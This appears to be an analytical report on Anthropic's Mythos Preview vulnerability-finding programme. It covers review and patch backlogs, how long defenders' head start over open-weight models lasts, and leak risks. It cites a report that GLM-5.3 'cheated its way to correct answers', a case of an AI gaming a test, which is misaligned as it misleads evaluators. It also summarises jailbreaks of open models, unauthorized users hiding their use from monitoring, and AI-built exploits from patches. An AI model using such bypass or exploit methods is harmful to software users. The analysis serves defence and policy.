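A patch in a project's source code doesn't protect people until it reaches the software they run. SRLabs, a German security research company, points out that the project must also ship a release containing the fix, and that the makers of other software must adopt it. For example, one of Mythos Preview's most serious findings was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit that forged certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used them to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The wolfSSL developers have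 patched the flaw, but the owner of a device usually can't replace one library inside it. The manufacturer has to include the new version in an update, and the owner then has to install it.

### The open-source count in May

By 22 May Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic gave these figures for the most serious ones:

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
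|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Reviewed by a person | 1,752 |
| Valid, at any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The model had rated 6,202 suspected flaws high or critical, and reviewers had checked 28% of them. Of those checked, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The estimate is sound only if the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones.

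The 530 reported flaws include 175 that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and that Anthropic sent to maintainers without review, so not all of the 530 are among the 1,094 confirmed ones. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, more than it had reported so far, and maintainers couldn't yet have fixed those. They had fixed 75, which is 14% of the 530 and about 1% of the 6,202.

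Anthropic offered three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to look for those fixes itself and probably misses some. And the people who repair open-source software were already overloaded, which Anthropic called a genuine problem.

The first reason is now much weaker. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities in 281 projects by 22 May, and the usual 90-day deadline had passed for all of them by 20 August. In early September its dashboard showed 421 fixes in total, including any for later reports. At least 1,175 of the flaws reported by May, or 74%, therefore still had no known fix. Some of these were probably duplicates or false alarms, and maintainers may have quietly fixed others, but overload most likely explains much of the rest.

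### The count in November

The May figures below for all severities come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
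| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers fixed flaws faster than before, and the share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number of findings that no outside firm had reviewed grew by more than 10,000, to 31,590. Between the two dates, the firms reviewed about 830 findings a month. At that rate, they would need more than three years to review the backlog, even if Claude found nothing new.

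Maintainers also seem to be falling behind. They had acknowledged 91% of the reports as of May and 71% as of November. Anthropic had sent some of the November reports only days earlier, so the real decline may be smaller.

There is a second backlog, of confirmed findings waiting to be reported. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as valid, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after such a review. Some of the difference is duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has many confirmed flaws it lacks the capacity to report. The other 3,225 reports sent to maintainers were not independently checked first.

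Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with hashes that let outsiders verify its findings later. On 2 November, 217 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were marked as fixed, about a third of the 629 fixes on the dashboard. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic reveals which project a flaw is in only when its disclosure window closes. Garrity noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and checked it too little. The dashboard's 629 is probably the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, but outsiders can check more of the details in the ledger.

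### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity used the ledger a week later in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls 217 fixes from 37,966 findings "a staggering failure". He had also found 442 CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) that he could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but Garrity keeps his list in a public repository where others can check it.

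Garrity's strongest point is that Anthropic announced thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws in April, but seven months later outsiders could examine only a few hundred. He accepts that AI is effective at finding vulnerabilities, but doubts that Anthropic's restricted model is as exceptional as the launch suggested.

Some of his other arguments are weaker. He writes that Anthropic recorded just 15 more fixes between September and November, which is true of the ledger, but the number on the dashboard rose by 208. He also describes the 7,349 ledger entries as findings "made public", but many are still only a hash with a date and a severity rating, so outsiders can't yet judge their value.

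Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,654. Anthropic uses the label for findings that repeat another of its own, and withdraws those that repeat a publicly known issue. The increase is therefore better evidence of careless sorting at Anthropic than of what Garrity took it to confirm, that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic holds them back. It also doesn't contradict the 94.2% of reviewed findings that Anthropic counts as real, because a duplicate is still a real bug.

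Only two flaws are known to have been exploited, and that low number is the hardest figure to interpret. One of the two was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and let a stranger read the site's database without logging in. Attackers might have ignored the other 440 even without the fixes, in which case fixing them achieved little. Or the programme may have succeeded because users installed the fixes before attackers could write exploits. The count is consistent with both explanations, and it omits any attack that nobody noticed.

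Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism on 11 November. But it had partly answered the criticism on 8 October, when it said that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". That explains why so few findings reach maintainers, but not why most of those that do remain unfixed.

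### Companies that repair their own code

Project Glasswing's partners report much larger numbers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Elektroniktidningen's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* classes 180 of the 271 as serious, 80 as moderate and 11 as minor. It adds that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April, compared with a record of 31 the year before.

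Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. In October CNA reported that the programme's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source search had found 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical.

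These figures don't show that the partners' searches were over 20 times as productive as the open-source one. Anthropic's open-source figures cover code that mostly belongs to other people, often volunteers, and outsiders can follow part of the process. The partners searched their own code and reported their own results, and most of the details remain private. The counts also refer to different stages between finding a bug and fixing it. Mozilla's 271 are fixed, Cloudflare's 2,000 are bugs it found, some unrelated to security, and the 129,000 are verified but not necessarily fixed.

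The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic calls it an undercount and expects the true number to be at least five times higher. An undercount is plausible, since the partners who didn't take part have surely found something. The factor of five is much less certain, because partners with impressive results may have been more willing to respond.

Mozilla's result is the most useful of these as evidence that early access can make software safer, because the company released the fixes in a specific version that people could install. It also suggests that companies are faster because the same organisation finds the flaw, knows the code, pays the engineers and decides when to release the fix, so nobody has to persuade an overworked person outside the organisation to act.

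Another of Anthropic's results supports this explanation. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a test version of Claude Security, customers used it with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. Code ownership seems to affect the number of fixes more than the choice of model does. The open-source figures are therefore a poor guide to how well Glasswing works inside companies, but they matter a great deal to companies that build on open-source code.

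### Three searches of curl

In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview ran it on 178,000 lines of code from curl, the data-transfer tool, and gave the report to curl's developers. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), one of the five flaws that the model listed as confirmed was a minor vulnerability, three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, nevertheless praised the report's explanations of about 20 other bugs. By then, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl.

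On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more. Aisle then searched curl and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort works for Aisle, which sells a competing product, but the episode is a warning against treating a search that finds nothing as proof that code is safe.

In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new free service for open-source projects. On 5 November its developers received a single email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Claude had rated one as medium and 44 as low, and that the email also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought 45 at once was a lot, but added that curl had asked for them and that somebody else would probably have reported the same flaws separately.

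VulnCheck reported that curl had published 34 of the reports by 9 November. The developers had assessed 25 of them, confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities and deciding that 19 were not vulnerabilities. They had yet to assess the other nine.

That is far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but the two figures measure different things. The dashboard covers findings that outside firms reviewed, mostly chosen for their severity, and counts a real bug as valid even if its maintainer won't fix it. The curl developers judged unreviewed, mostly minor findings by their own definition of a vulnerability. Their figure is closer to a maintainer's daily experience, since rejecting a report also takes time.

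### Sending unreviewed reports

OSS Scanner is Anthropic's response to its shortage of reviewers. It periodically scans enrolled projects and emails the results. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company's warning that the reports come "without human review or triage". Anthropic argues that skipping this step allows faster and more frequent scans. Maintainers can specify which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity, which should prevent some of the misunderstandings that curl encountered in May.

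Before launching the service, Anthropic had penetration testers assess 97 high and critical findings that an early version had made in 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. The test shows that the scanner rarely reports serious flaws that don't exist, but it didn't measure the scanner's reliability on minor ones, which made up nearly everything curl received.

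Help Net Security quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling". He found Anthropic's reports, including the raw ones, as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said a report with a working exploit lets an engineer verify the flaw right away. So when Anthropic skips the review, a skilled team hears about flaws sooner and may lose little.

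Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more. Projects can pause the reports or leave. A neglected library with one overworked maintainer isn't a good candidate, although its flaws may be just as dangerous. Anthropic sets no 90-day deadline for unreviewed findings unless it later validates them, so maintainers don't have to rush out fixes for false alarms, but a real flaw could stay unfixed indefinitely without users knowing.

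More money might help with the repairs. TNW (2026) read the $35 million in credits that Anthropic offered in August as an attempt to address the shortage of patches. The credits pay for using a model, which can draft and test a fix, but they don't pay maintainers for their time. Someone who understands the project still has to decide whether the fix is right.

### Installing the fix

How a fix reaches users depends largely on the product. Firefox normally updates itself, so most of its users were protected from the 271 flaws with little effort. An organisation that runs its own servers has to notice that a patch exists, check that it won't break anything and find a time to restart the machines.

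Finding more vulnerabilities adds to this work. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of patches in its releases to keep growing for some time.

Infosecurity Magazine reported in October on a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that organisations typically take three months to patch exploited vulnerabilities. An organisation that took that long would still be exposed when Anthropic published the full technical details, usually 45 days after a patch is released.

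*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls the slowest group "trailing-edge organizations". These firms depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle with basic tasks such as installing patches quickly. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks. A business's policy may not match how quickly it patches, but the figure suggests that many businesses don't patch promptly.

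Murphy and Stone think this neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. Breaking into a company used to take skilled people at many stages, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them. A small manufacturer with outdated servers could expect attackers to choose a richer company. If AI does much of the work, attacking that manufacturer may become worthwhile.

They also expect attackers to develop exploits sooner, so a slow company that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow. Their paper is a forecast published before Mythos Preview, but the difference it describes between leading and trailing organisations fits Glasswing's results, where the partners with the most impressive figures already had good engineers.

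Trailing organisations depend on their suppliers for fixes and must install them before attackers catch up. Murphy and Stone observe that such companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack, which would be too late.

Anthropic therefore also recommends protections that don't depend on a patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, thorough logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In the British survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, so many businesses that patch slowly probably lack it too.

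## How long the head start lasts

The time that users have to install fixes depends on how the head start ends.

### Three ways a head start can end

A competitor can match the model with its own closed model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* reports that GPT-5.5 took over a simulated company network in only two of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. By the summer, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing.

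A rival company's closed model doesn't end the head start by itself, because the company can still block attackers from using it. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and caused no catastrophe. But the head start then depends on every company with such a model keeping it from attackers. The Chinese firm 360 Security Technology has announced a system that its founder called "China's version of Mythos", and Anthropic has no say in who uses it.

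An open-weight model ends the head start more completely, since nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it. Attackers may also get the capability by stealing a login, tricking a public model past its safeguards or, if they work for a state, training a model in secret. These successes tend to stay hidden, so there is no useful average for how long they take. Most published estimates concern the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a capability that a closed model showed first. This lag is best treated as an upper limit on the head start, because the other routes can only shorten it.

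### Measuring the open-weight lag

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests, then counting the months between an open model's release and that of the closed model it matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

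The lag was longer on the simulated company network, where the attack has 32 steps and AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't among the strongest at hacking.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests.

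Other measurements fall in or near the same range. In a study published in April, Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, rated 291 hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trailed the best closed models by about 5.7 months. The length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model could.

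In May, Epoch AI found that the lag in general capability had averaged four months since January, using an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) used Epoch AI's separate index of cyber skills and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the lag had grown since AISI's study in July, because the two organisations used different tests and models.

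### Forecasts for Mythos-class models

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. It described this as the continuation of a long-term trend and showed no calculation. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, the forecast implied a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months. Andrew Strait of AISI was less optimistic that same week, estimating that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against cyberattacks, told organisations that they had three to five months before AI-driven exploits started to become normal.

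The most official warning, and the vaguest, came on 22 June, when leaders of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The document gives no method for this estimate, and CyberScoop notes that it doesn't specifically cite classified sources. CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that the public would have broad access to such hacking abilities within the year, but the quoted sentence is about how soon the best models will transform attack and defence. The warning supports the agencies' advice to patch faster, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the lag is closer to four months or twelve.

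### GLM-5.3

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Anthropic had forecast that many companies would have such models, so a single one doesn't refute the forecast, though it is enough for attackers.

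GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could be due to chance. Working with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that reads a visitor's files when they open a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

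Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to call Z.ai's model dangerous. Other tests put GLM-5.3 further back. Barry's result suggests a lag of six to seven months, which, counted back from August, gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios with many dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but that closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. So GLM-5.3 probably matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits while trailing it at longer attacks.

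Anthropic's newer models were also well ahead of GLM-5.3 by then. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 had produced about twice as many full exploits as GLM-5.3, and Mythos 5 had produced even more, probably from the same number of attempts. Defenders with those models still had a head start on anything GLM-5.3 couldn't do.

No wave of attacks followed immediately. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing, more than a month after the weights came out, that little had visibly changed and that the world would have been "more or less fine" with an open Mythos in April. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", followed in late October. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. It is impossible to tell from the disclosures alone whether attackers or defenders gained more from open models, since many may come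 from people repairing software. He also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a browser exploit still has to get victims to visit the malicious website.

### Why the lag differs from task to task

Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, tested GLM-5.2 on one class of flaw, the insecure direct object reference. A website has this flaw if, for example, a customer can change the invoice number in a web address and see somebody else's invoice. With only a simple prompt, GLM-5.2 got an F1 score of 39%, while the best result for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was 37%. F1 combines the share of real flaws that a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.17 per flaw found, roughly an eighth of what the leading closed models cost.

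The lead is only two points, on one class of flaw. Semgrep also ran Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and neither beat Opus 4.6, so the test doesn't seem to track general ability closely. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was producing working exploits at scale, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that."

A joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes supported him. In July they examined Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but gained full control with none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average. Yet in one of ten attempts it completed the simulated takeover of a company network, a task no model before Mythos Preview had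 completed.

The number of steps that must all go right explains part of this difference. As a simplification, suppose one model succeeds at each step of an exploit 95% of the time and another 85% of the time. They perform similarly on a one-step task, but on a 16-step task the first succeeds 44% of the time and the second 7%. Real models can retry a failed step, which narrows the gap, but a small difference in reliability still matters far more in a long exploit than in spotting a missing check.

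By the same arithmetic, a modest improvement can close a wide gap quickly. Dennison's remark was out of date within weeks, when GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A large difference in scores is therefore a poor guide to how many months defenders have left.

Scores on finding flaws may also make open models look closer to closed models than they are. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and found that GLM-5.3's memorisation of code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can detect what has changed, but this won't help it find flaws in software that wasn't in its training data. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear how much memorisation distorts the comparison.

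Attackers may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could already use a private model without guardrails to run teams of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The head start may have ended in June for attacks like those Saxe describes, which rely on many ordinary tasks and few new exploits.

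### Aisle's test with small models

If admirers of Aisle's experiment are right about what it shows, defenders had hardly any head start. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes how Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave a range of models the code excerpts from Anthropic's published examples. Eight models caught the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, or fragments of text. Each model also suggested a plausible way to exploit the flaw, though none proposed Mythos Preview's method of splitting an oversized payload across several requests.

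The models' results varied widely on the OpenBSD flaw. One open model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the entire publicly described attack and proposed a fix close to the actual patch. Another, Qwen3 32B, had done well on the FreeBSD flaw but described the faulty OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios".

Giving a model the right excerpt spares it the search and also hides how often it raises false alarms. For example, a model might always flag a seriously flawed function but also flag 5% of harmless ones. It would get a perfect score if given only the flawed function. In a program with 10,000 functions, only one of them seriously flawed, it would flag that one and about 500 harmless ones, and somebody would have to check them all.

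Aisle's own work suggests that this matters. Aisle showed models code that seems to put a user's input straight into a database query but discards the input a few lines later, so there is no flaw. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6 clearly got this right.

Good tooling can do some of the searching that Aisle did by hand. When Cloudflare used Mythos Preview, it ran about 50 narrow searches at once, each for one class of attack, and had a different model try to disprove every finding. An attacker could organise small open models in the same way. Aisle's result is good evidence that open models could recognise these flaws by April if someone pointed them to the right place, but it is weak evidence of how far they lag in finding flaws or writing exploits.

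### Which flaws can defenders close in time?

Defenders close a flaw in time if

finding + checking + patching + installation < lag.

If a maintainer takes two weeks to write a patch and users take 45 days to install it, the two steps take 59 days. Both figures are assumptions, and two weeks is optimistic given how many reported flaws remain unfixed. With a lag of four months (about 122 days), defenders would have 63 days after getting the model to find and confirm a flaw, and with a lag of seven months (about 213 days), they would have 154.

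Without a queue, that leaves defenders a fairly comfortable margin. A flaw that a model finds on day 30 and a reviewer confirms a week later is closed by day 96, before either lag ends. But if organisations take three months to install a patch, as Moody's found typical for exploited flaws, the flaw is closed only on day 141, after the shorter lag has ended.

A review queue delays each finding by the number of findings ahead of it divided by the number reviewers check each day. On 22 May, 45 days after Project Glasswing began, 4,450 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were still waiting for review. Outside firms have since reviewed about 830 findings a month, or 27 a day. If they had worked only on these, they would have needed about 165 days to clear them.

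| | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Days before attackers catch up | 122 | 213 |
| Last day to confirm a flaw | 63 | 154 |
| Days left for review after 22 May | 18 | 109 |
| Queued findings checked in time | about 490 (11%) | about 2,970 (67%) |

All 4,450 findings existed by day 45, so every one could have met either deadline if reviewers had checked it immediately. Because findings wait in a queue for review, about one in nine meets the shorter deadline and two in three meet the longer. If the deadline is instead the roughly 143 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, about a quarter meet it. Faster review would have helped as much as a longer lag. A company that checks and repairs its own code avoids this queue, but may have its own backlog.

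The calculation treats users as safe until the lag ends, which is too optimistic once a patch is public. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 18 Firefox patches, the model built working exploits from eight. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a similar result for GLM-5.3. That model built exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

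### What could change the lag

Developers can copy a stronger model's skills by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. On 8 September the NSA (America's signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cyber agency CISA warned that AI companies based in China were doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse most requests for exploits, which leaves imitators few examples to learn from. If so, restricting access to a model lengthens the lag, because outsiders can't collect its answers.

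GLM-5.3 casts doubt on how much protection this gives. eWeek reports that Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits all the gains to further training, which used trial and error and artificial tasks. According to Axios, the training included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. If Z.ai's account is complete, it achieved those gains in two months without Anthropic's answers or a new base model.

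American export controls on advanced chips are meant to create a shortage of computing power, which would slow this kind of training as well as the building of new base models. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, presents GLM-5.2 as what the controls were supposed to prevent. The controls may still have delayed it, since nobody knows how soon Z.ai would have built it with unlimited chips. The engineer who blogs as jyn expects that banning sales of new hardware would extend the head start only a little, because people would keep the machines they have. Chip controls therefore do more to slow the training of new models than to stop attackers from using existing ones such as GLM-5.3-Flash, which already runs on a graphics card that costs about $6,000.

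Export controls can also waste part of the head start. In June, the American government's order made Anthropic suspend Mythos 5, so defenders lost access to it while Chinese developers kept working.

The simplest way to lengthen the lag is to withhold a model's weights. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. Under the assumptions above, two weeks is long enough to write a patch but leaves no time to install it. A longer delay works only if every developer with a comparable model agrees to it.

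In September jyn thought a GLM model would likely match GPT-6 Astra within a year. A lag of a year would be longer than any of the measurements suggest, but defenders can use only the time left after they get the capability. Two months after Astra's release, most Daybreak Red customers were still waiting for a model with its exploit-writing abilities.

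## How findings and capabilities leak during restricted access

Attackers may gain a restricted model's capabilities before an open-weight model catches up if someone misuses a partner's access or steals the model. They can also learn about the flaws it has found without using the model, from a stolen report, a published patch or a search of their own.

### The April access incident

A few people in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the access two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

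Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked for Anthropic as an outside contractor, which gave the others a way in. They then guessed where the model was located from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices, which they had learned from data that hackers stole from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group used the model continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

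The unauthorized users' known use of the model was harmless. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group gave the model only simple tasks, such as making websites, and avoided security questions so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The public evidence for this comes from an anonymous source, and Anthropic's own records would be better evidence.

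David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only argument was that a random Discord group had gained access to it.

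Choosing partners more carefully wouldn't have prevented the April incident, since the group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers.

### Stolen weights

A developer can close a misused account, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they don't need a copy of the weights. A thief would have to take the weights from Anthropic or one of these cloud companies, which is presumably much harder than using someone else's login.

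Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without classifiers or monitoring and could train it to stop refusing requests. Defenders would lose their head start over that thief, and the developer might not know. Other attackers would gain nothing unless the thief shared the copy. A government that stole the weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, so defenders might keep their advantage over ordinary criminals even after losing it against the most capable attacker.

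### Stored findings

A list of unfixed flaws can be more useful to an attacker than the model. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview writes a report on each flaw it finds, with steps to reproduce the flaw and an exploit that demonstrates it. A stolen report would save the thief as much work as it saves the maintainer.

On 2 November, 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known fix. The company also held many confirmed flaws that it had not yet had the capacity to report. Copies of these reports are spread across Anthropic, its six outside review firms and the 680 open-source projects to which it has sent them.

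An attacker who broke into one project's email would find seven or eight reports on average. The review firms are more attractive targets, because they had examined 6,376 findings by November, more than a thousand per firm. Glasswing's partners also keep lists of flaws in their own products, but they can shorten those lists by fixing the flaws.

### What a patch gives away

When a maintainer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw, according to Carlini and colleagues. Mythos Preview did it for several Linux flaws with no human help, starting from each flaw's catalogue number and the patch's identifier. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. Another, which combined two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such exploits often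 depend on how a particular system is set up, so an attacker might still have to adapt them.

In April, restricting Mythos Preview probably kept this speed from most attackers, because the best public Claude model could hardly write exploits. That protection had weakened by October, when GLM-5.3 was building exploits from Firefox's published fixes at a similar cost. The two kernel embargoes that collapsed within hours in May show that people can also work quickly without a restricted model.

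Evidence from real attacks is less alarming. CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. But the count doesn't measure how soon after a patch attackers exploited the flaws, and it ends before the release of GLM-5.3. Experiments have shown that AI can cut the time from patch to exploit to hours, but it is unclear how often attackers have done this so far.

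A successful defender-first programme leaks more findings this way, because every fix it produces reveals a flaw to attackers. In May, Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, argued in a reply to Lang on a security mailing list that vendors should still coordinate their fixes, because AI makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch. If an exploit follows soon after the first patch, everyone who ships the same code needs to patch at the same time.

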